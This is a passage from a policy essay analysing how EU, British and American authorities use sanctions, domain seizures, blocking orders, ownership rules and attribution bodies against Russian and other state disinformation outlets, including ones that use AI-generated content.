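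The Trump administration also opposes many state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asking federal agencies to consider national disclosure standards that would override them. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Its supporters argue that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. That is a reasonable concern for AI developers, but it hardly applies to a law that only requires operators to disclose their bots.

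### Labels on the talk show

The machine-dubbed talk show in ten languages needs both labels. In the EU, a host's cloned voice speaking Spanish or Polish probably makes the programme a deep fake, even if the translation is accurate, because the host never spoke those words in that language. The company that supplies the dubbing software must mark the audio, and the broadcaster must tell viewers that the voice is synthetic. Having editors check the script does not remove the broadcaster's duty, because the editorial exemption covers only text. If the broadcaster used machine-translated subtitles instead, it could avoid this duty by having someone review them properly.

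The origin label depends on the platform. A CGTN show carries the CGTN logo everywhere, and viewers on YouTube, Facebook or TikTok may also see a notice about Chinese state funding or control. On X they see at most a country name. Distributing an RT show in the EU is unlawful however it is labeled.

CGTN would face few practical consequences for leaving out the AI label, since a fine would be hard to collect in Beijing. Regulators could use the Digital Services Act to press the platforms to label the videos. The show would not normally count as foreign interference in Britain, because a broadcaster that puts its own name on a programme does not misrepresent who is speaking. A dubbed version that made the host appear to say things they had not said might qualify.

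### Labels on the local paper

The unbranded local site must put an AI label on the rewritten articles unless it can name someone who reviewed them and takes responsibility for them. Its operators will probably do neither. If they used Claude, Anthropic's watermark might show that a machine had worked on a 500-word article. But it could not identify TASS as the source or connect the article to the other sites in the network, because every Claude customer's text carries the same kind of mark. If the operators ran their own model, the articles might have no watermark.

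A platform cannot label the origin of the site's account until someone has identified who runs it. Under the Digital Services Act, a large platform can still act on signs of coordination, such as fake accounts posting the site's links at the same moment, without knowing whether the operators work for Moscow or merely sympathize with it.

The British offence fits the site's behaviour well, since pretending to be a local newspaper is a misrepresentation of identity, but the foreign power element is harder to establish. Ofcom's rules for platforms cover posts that promote the articles but not the operator's own website, and a moderator who sees one link to a plausible story about a hospital closure has no reasonable grounds to infer a foreign government's involvement. An intelligence service or a research group might have such grounds, and would need a quick way to pass the evidence on.

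## Acting against networks, infrastructure and ownership

The operators of a covert news site can replace it in an afternoon, but it is harder for them to replace their staff, their sponsors or a hosting company that ignores complaints. Since 2024 governments have increasingly acted against these people and companies instead of trying to name every outlet in advance. This answers the evasion argument's fourth premise, that sites and names change faster than the law can list them. The authorities must still show that a foreign state is involved, although some of the new measures require much less evidence than a criminal court would.

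### Sanctions for destabilising activities

In October 2024 the Council of the EU created a sanctions regime for people who take part in Russian government actions that threaten democracy, security or stability in the EU or elsewhere. The grounds include sabotage, cyberattacks, and "information manipulation and interference". The Council can freeze a listed person's assets, forbid anyone in the EU to give them money, and ban them from entering or travelling through the EU. The first listings in December 2024 covered 16 people and three organisations, according to European Interest's *EU issues first listings in response to Russian hybrid threats*. They included a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and a disinformation network in Africa.

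The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/964* (2025) added three more tools, each with its own list:

- Operators may not broadcast content by a listed media organisation or advertise in it, and its EU licences are suspended.
- Nobody may deal in listed physical assets, such as network equipment, that have served Russian information manipulation.
- Nobody may do business with listed companies that give the manipulators technical help, or with listed foreign banks and crypto firms that process their supporters' payments.

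The Council adopted the regulation with all three lists empty. In April 2026 it acted against Euromore, a media platform that recycles Kremlin claims for European readers. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes at Russian propaganda tools with sanctions against hybrid operations* describes an asset freeze but no broadcasting ban. The media list uses the same phrase as the 2022 ban, "any content by" a listed outlet, so it would raise the same doubts about rewritten articles. A freeze avoids those doubts because it applies to the organisation's money.

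By then the regime covered 69 people and 19 organisations. In June the Council added ten people and one organisation, including an influencer, a public relations specialist and a bishop, according to Euronews' *An influencer and a bishop among EU-sanctioned pro-Russian actors* (2026). In November it added the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind the Doppelgänger operation, along with 24 of its staff and six commentators, according to Martin's *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (2026).

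The published evidence varies greatly in strength. The reasons for the two earlier listings below come from the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025), and those for the others come from press accounts.

| Listed | Conduct alleged | Stated link to the Russian state |
|---|---|---|
| Social Design Agency, November 2026 | Large disinformation campaigns, including cloned news sites | The presidential administration finances and controls them |
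| Aleksey Stefanov, Sputnik journalist, November 2026 | Running Telegram channels for the Baltic states | Money from Pravfond, a foundation tied to the Russian government |
| John Mark Dougan, December 2025 | Running the CopyCop fake news sites | Reports linking him to the GRU and a Moscow think tank |
| Jacques Baud, former Swiss colonel, December 2025 | Appearing on pro-Russian programmes and spreading conspiracy theories | None beyond repeating propaganda |

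The evidence against the Social Design Agency is the most detailed. The Insider (2026) had obtained internal documents and hacked correspondence between the agency's staff and the presidential administration. In its reasons, the Council names Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, as the official who must approve the agency's major operations abroad. Hacked files are hard to rely on, especially when they come from a company whose staff forged documents and called the results "augmented reality". But these files match an independent account from American prosecutors, who had already named Kiriyenko in 2024.

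### What happened after the listings

The Social Design Agency kept working after the EU placed it under a different set of sanctions in July 2023, and according to The Insider it later ran campaigns in Armenia and Israel. Listing its staff, who include caricaturists and a system administrator, gives each of them a personal reason to leave. But someone in Moscow with no European bank account loses little except the chance to visit Europe, and Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 employees. The prospect of being listed may put off job applicants, though nobody has measured that effect.

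Sanctions did not stop the Pravda network either. The Council sanctioned its operator, Tigerweb, and Tigerweb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025. By the following spring, researchers counted about 50% more sites than an earlier count had found, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

Britain provides the clearest example of a sanctions listing having an effect. In December 2025 the government sanctioned Euromore and Golos, two supposedly independent news sites, and both stopped regular operations, according to the UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*. Two new sites, Euroview and Govorit, then replaced them, and Britain sanctioned those in May 2026. The operators therefore lost two established names and any readers who did not follow them to the new sites, but they could start again as soon as they had registered new domains. Euromore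 may already have been inactive when the EU listed it in April 2026.

Britain and the EU announced their first joint package of cyber sanctions on 13 July 2026. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, told Powers of the Kyiv Independent that the two had never before aligned their measures ahead of an announcement. They still chose different targets. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* lists 24, including ten people behind the military blog Rybar. Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026) reports that the EU listed nine people and four organisations under its separate cyber regime, but not Rybar.

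Sanctioning employees works best against operations that need many of them. Britain has sanctioned 66 people from the Social Design Agency. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that state-linked groups in Iran and China, and a private Israeli company, had begun running influence campaigns with largely autonomous AI systems. If such systems let an operation run with three people instead of 66, a government would have fewer people to identify or deter from joining, and fewer people could leak the operation's files.

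### The objections to listing people

Since the EU sanctioned him in December 2025, Jacques Baud, who lives in Brussels, has had no working bank account and no income. He also cannot lawfully travel through the EU to Switzerland, which has not adopted the sanctions regime. Bernhard Wegener, a German law professor, uses the case to attack the regime in *The EU Sanctions against Jacques Baud* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Wegener finds Baud's claim that Ukraine provoked its own invasion misleading, but thinks the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it as opinion. The Council is supposed to punish support for Russian government actions, but it has published nothing that shows how Baud is connected to them. Baud says he has not appeared in Russian media since the invasion.

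EU judges upheld the ban on RT France because the Russian state controlled the channel, and the sanctions on Dmitry Kiselev partly because he headed a state news agency. Baud had no comparable position. Wegener quotes the criterion for listing Baud as covering "coordinated" information manipulation, but the 2025 text is looser and omits that word. A person can now be listed for "otherwise facilitating" uncoordinated manipulation, provided that the Council connects this to the Russian government.

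The procedure is a separate problem, because national governments agree a listing unanimously and the person finds out only when it takes effect. EU courts accept this because a warning would let people move their money first. That reasoning makes sense for an oligarch, but much less for a pensioner whose alleged misconduct consists of published interviews. The Council would lose very little by hearing such people before listing them.

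Listed people can challenge the decision afterwards, but only within a time limit. The General Court dismissed the case of Xavier Moreau, a French commentator listed on the same day as Baud, because he had filed it too late (Lester, *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*, 2026). People who win may still remain under sanctions. In November 2026 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc's 2023 listing, but he stayed on an updated list (The Insider, *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc*, 2026). Oleg Tkach's case had the same outcome (Meduza, *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator*, 2026). Both men were listed under other sanctions regimes. It is defensible for the Council to relist someone for better reasons, but it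 means the person can win in court and still have no access to their money.

Defenders of the sanctions regime can reply that judges enforce limits. Since the *Kadi* judgment of 2013, the EU authorities have had to substantiate at least one of their reasons for a listing, and they cannot win simply by telling the judges that the evidence is secret. In September 2026 the EU's court ruled that Russia's autocratic system did not by itself justify freezing the assets of Russia-linked companies, according to Euronews' *Putin's regime not enough to freeze Russia-linked firms, EU rules* (2026). In cases against propagandists, secrecy seems a smaller problem than thin evidence, because much of the material is public. The British government acknowledges that some of its analysis comes from open sources and that contradictory information may exist.

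A narrower criterion would answer much of the objection. If the Council had to show payment, employment, instructions or a concealed identity, it could still list Stefanov and the Social Design Agency, and probably Dougan, but it could not list Baud based on the reasons it has published.

### Seizing and blocking addresses

On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 domains used by Doppelgänger, many of which imitated news sites such as the Washington Post's. To seize a domain, an FBI agent gives a judge a sworn statement, and the judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe the domain was involved in a crime. If there is, the company that manages the domain name (the registry) or the one that sells it (the registrar) must redirect visitors to a government notice. No defendant has to appear, so the government can seize a domain even when the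 people using it are out of reach, as long as the registry or registrar is American.

The department relied on trademark and money laundering law, so it did not have to argue that the articles were false or harmful. Copying a newspaper's logo infringes its trademark whatever the article contains. Trademark law is a strong basis for action against cloned sites, but it doesn't help against sites with original names.

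An earlier American case is more relevant to unbranded sites. In October 2020 the Justice Department seized 92 domains that it said Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used unlawfully. Four of them posed as independent news outlets and targeted American readers, and the department argued that their operators should have registered as foreign agents. The registration law gave it grounds to seize those domains, even though the law can hardly punish anyone in Tehran.

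The main weakness of these measures is that operators can replace what they lose. After the Justice Department seized presstv.com in June 2021, Iran's Press TV continued at an Iranian web address that American registries do not control. Doppelgänger was still posting on X in July 2025, ten months after it lost its domains.

Copyright owners have faced the same problem for longer, and courts have designed orders that cover future copies. In 2011 the High Court in London told the internet provider BT to block Newzbin2, a piracy site, and any other address used mainly to reach it. In 2017 the court let the Premier League update the list of blocked servers during football matches. That order expired at the end of the season. Hosting companies received notice of it and could ask the court to change it.

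For state media, a court or regulator could order providers to block a listed outlet and its copies, then add new addresses without a fresh case each time. The EU's criteria for mirror entities would supply the legal test. This answers the fourth premise because the blocklist can change as quickly as the sites do. It suits RT's own mirrors, which are easy to recognise. An unbranded site that rewrites RIA Novosti's articles needs an investigation first, so such sites can be added only as fast as investigators can identify them.

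Fast blocking also causes mistakes. Italy's anti-piracy system requires providers to block an address within 30 minutes of a report, and in October 2024 it cut off Google Drive for several hours. Blocking a newspaper by mistake during an election would be worse. In *OOO Flavus v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for blocking entire opposition news sites without adequate safeguards. A European scheme would therefore need to notify site owners, give reasons and offer them a quick hearing before a judge.

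### Hosts and registrars

Some companies sell "bulletproof hosting", meaning they refuse to act on complaints about the sites they host. Britain sanctioned one provider, AEZA Group, in November 2025 for hosting the Social Design Agency's campaigns. The EU sanctioned another, Media Land, in July 2026, along with its owner and a sister company, but for enabling cyberattacks. European companies may not provide funds to a sanctioned host. This can disrupt hundreds of sites without anyone having to identify each one, but the host's lawful customers also lose service.

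Ordinary hosts and registrars need a different kind of pressure, because most don't want to work for the Kremlin and don't know when they are doing so. NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, requires registries and registrars to collect accurate details about domain owners, verify them, and answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours. Careful site operators can get around this by naming a front company or buying from a reseller outside the EU, but operators make mistakes, as the Falsos Amigos registration showed.

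### Foreign control without a test of content

A law based on ownership lets the authorities act without judging what an outlet publishes. The US Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 forbids app stores and hosting companies to support certain apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the owner sells them. A 20% stake held by people or companies from those countries is enough to count as control. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each user. The act names TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and lets the president designate other apps.

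The Supreme Court upheld the law as it applied to TikTok in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, without dissent. The justices assumed that the law affected free speech but held that its main provisions were content-neutral, because it applied whatever people posted and served to stop China from collecting data on TikTok's 170 million American users, an interest unrelated to any message. The government therefore had to meet a moderate standard of justification instead of the strictest one. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%.

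The government had also argued that China could secretly change what users saw. The Court did not rely on this argument because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data concerns alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed the omission: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The appeal court had accepted both arguments under a stricter test, but the Supreme Court has left open whether the risk of manipulation can justify such a law.

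The TikTok decision gives little support for a law against foreign state media. The statute covers apps with more than a million monthly users on which people post material for each other, so it doesn't cover RT's website. Congress could write a broader law, but a news site collects far less data than TikTok, so the government would have to rely on its fear of what the site publishes. A court would probably treat such a law as a restriction on content. Americans also have a right to receive foreign publications, as the Supreme Court held in *Lamont*. The decision's reasoning applies better to a chatbot from a foreign adversary, because people type private information into it, but most chatbots also fall outside the statute's current definition.

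Ownership rules can cover the press. Since 2024, British merger law has barred foreign states from gaining control or influence over British newspapers, with an exception, added in 2025, for passive stakes of up to 15%. The rule applies without proof of biased coverage and does not regulate what journalists write. But it only protects existing newspapers from being bought, so it does not stop a state from starting a fake newspaper with a language model.

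Ownership rules partly address the second premise, because the authorities need to prove only who owns a company, not who ordered each article. If a front company or fictitious investor hides the real owner, they still need an ordinary investigation.

### Who identifies the state

France's VIGINUM, created in 2021, acts only where foreign operators use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception. It does not judge whether claims are true or investigate domestic actors. These limits protect it from the accusation that it is a ministry of truth. It published its report on the Pravda network in February 2024, and the EU sanctioned Tigerweb 17 months later. France's strategy for 2026 to 2030 strengthens VIGINUM's role, invests in attribution and links its work to enforcement of the Digital Services Act, according to the non-profit EU DisinfoLab.

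In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. "Disrupt" goes beyond VIGINUM's mandate, and nobody has said which powers it refers to. Martin (2026) notes in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that several departments currently share responsibility for sanctions, domain seizures and regulation. Sophie Williams-Dunning of RUSI told him that a unit inside the Cabinet Office would differ greatly from an agency accountable to Parliament. She also said that the interference offence had been hard to use partly because foreign orchestration is difficult to prove, and that solving this should be one of the centre's first tasks.

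Pryce (2026), in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, supports the idea but wants the government to settle the centre's role quickly. Chatham House's *In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) calls the centre vital but argues that the UK must also make better use of its existing resources. The two positions are compatible. Ofcom lacks the expertise to identify foreign interference, so even a small centre would help if it could give platforms and Ofcom an assessment they could act on within hours.

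Another worry is whether the British centre can survive accusations of censorship, which ended a similar American board in 2022. Nina Jankowicz, who briefly led that board, raises the question in Jankowicz (2026), *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*. A mistaken attribution would make survival harder. In April 2018 British officials described the Twitter account Ian56789 as a Russian bot, and the next day its owner, a British man, appeared on Sky News. It is also common to confuse one real network with another. Researchers traced the false story about Zelensky's yachts to DC Weekly, while The Insider reports that Social Design Agency staff spread it. Both may be right, since Russian operations repeat each other's false stories.

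A public body can reduce the harm from such errors if it publishes its evidence and how confident it is, corrects its mistakes openly, and names individuals only when it can defend the claim in court. VIGINUM's focus on deceptive behaviour helps, because whether an account is fake does not depend on which government runs it. Some sources must remain secret, however, and in those cases the body should be able to warn a platform but should not expect a judge to accept its claims without seeing the evidence.

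### What an AI company can prove

AI companies can see the instructions an operator gives their models, which investigators rarely can. In May 2024 OpenAI reported closing accounts that it linked to Doppelgänger, whose operators had used OpenAI's models to write comments and translate articles. In June 2025 it described a Chinese operation whose members had also asked ChatGPT to help write a performance review of their own campaign. That request is closer to proof of an organised employer than anything in the published posts. According to EU DisinfoLab, a report from early 2026 covers a Chinese operation that spread AI-generated content across platforms, as well as operators who used several companies' models at different stages of their work. When operators split their work this way, no single company sees the whole operation.

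Such a report is weak evidence in court because it contains a company's conclusions but usually not the records behind them. Prosecutors would need the account's logs, payment details and network addresses, which they would normally get with a warrant. They would also need an employee who could explain how the company keeps these records. The records can show that an account produced a text, but they may not show who was typing or who gave that person orders.

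Each step in tracing articles to a state adds uncertainty. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that the articles came from a particular account, 85% sure that a certain contractor's employee used it, and 80% sure that the contractor was working for a state. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps are correct, they can be about 65% sure of the whole chain. That might justify closing the account, and perhaps seizing a domain, but not convicting anyone. Bank records or leaked correspondence can strengthen the link to the state, but the AI company seldom has either.

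AI companies decide for themselves who is running an influence operation on their services, close the account and sometimes publish the accusation, and the user may have no effective appeal. Closing an account does limited harm, because the user can go to a competitor or run a model on their own computer. A public accusation is more serious, so companies should publish enough detail for outside researchers to check it. Commercial and political interests could affect whom a company names, although OpenAI's reports have included an Israeli firm as well as Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations.

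### Retaliation

Russia's blocking of European media was a predictable response to sanctions, but retaliation has also come from the United States, which was less expected. Besides Thierry Breton, US travel bans covered Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, whose organisations monitor online content. EU DisinfoLab reports that von Hodenberg told members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that the Digital Services Act relies on evidence from groups like these. The State Department was also developing a website, freedom.gov, to let Europeans see content that their own laws restrict, reportedly with a built-in VPN. If the site gave Europeans access to RT, its users could get around address blocking.

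The risk of retaliation affects which measures are worth taking, even though it does not make a measure unjust. A sanctions listing that hardly inconveniences a blogger in Moscow may not be worth it if Russia responds by closing a European newspaper's bureau there. Governments that depend on private researchers for evidence could at least help those researchers keep their bank accounts and access to data.

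### The local paper

An unbranded news site that publishes rewritten agency copy is easier to act against with these tools than with the broadcasting ban, provided its sponsor is Russian. The EU could list the site's operators, as it listed Dougan, without deciding whether a paraphrased article still counts as RIA Novosti content. It could also list them if their source were TASS, which the ban does not cover. The Council would need evidence that the operators were serving the Russian government, and their posing as locals would help to show manipulation.

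Whether American authorities could seize the site would depend on its domain and the legal grounds. The site copies nobody's trademark, so prosecutors would have to trace money or instructions to show that its operators should have registered as foreign agents or that a sanctioned organisation was paying for it. A British sanctions listing would be awkward if the site wrote mostly about hospital closures, because listings so far rest mainly on destabilising Ukraine or on ties to the Russian government.

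If the copy came from Xinhua, much of this would not apply. The EU's destabilisation regime covers only Russian government actions, and neither the EU nor Britain has a comparable one for China. Investigators could publish the connection and platforms could remove fake accounts, but the operators would keep their assets.

Even against a Russian operation, a successful listing would probably gain only a few months. The operators would then set up a new site, roughly as happened when Euromore was replaced, and could use a language model to fill it with an archive of articles in a day. Regaining readers and search rankings would take them longer.

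### The commentator

Seizing domains and sanctioning hosts do little against the paid commentator, who uses his real name and an account on a major platform. Ownership rules don't help either, because he owns his channel. If he lived in the EU and Russia was paying him, a sanctions listing would affect him more than anyone else in these cases. He would lose access to his bank account, sponsors and platform income without a trial, and a publisher who kept paying him could be committing a crime.

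Whether that is justified depends on the payments. Money that RT sends through a front company turns an opinion into a service for a foreign government, and the Council described no such link in Baud's case. If the Council has the bank records, it can defend the listing, though requiring disclosure of the payments would be a more proportionate first response. If it has only his videos, it cannot distinguish him from someone who holds the same views without being paid.

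An EU asset freeze would have little effect on an American commentator who stays in the United States, apart from the loss of European trips and sponsors. If CGTN were paying him, the regime would not apply.
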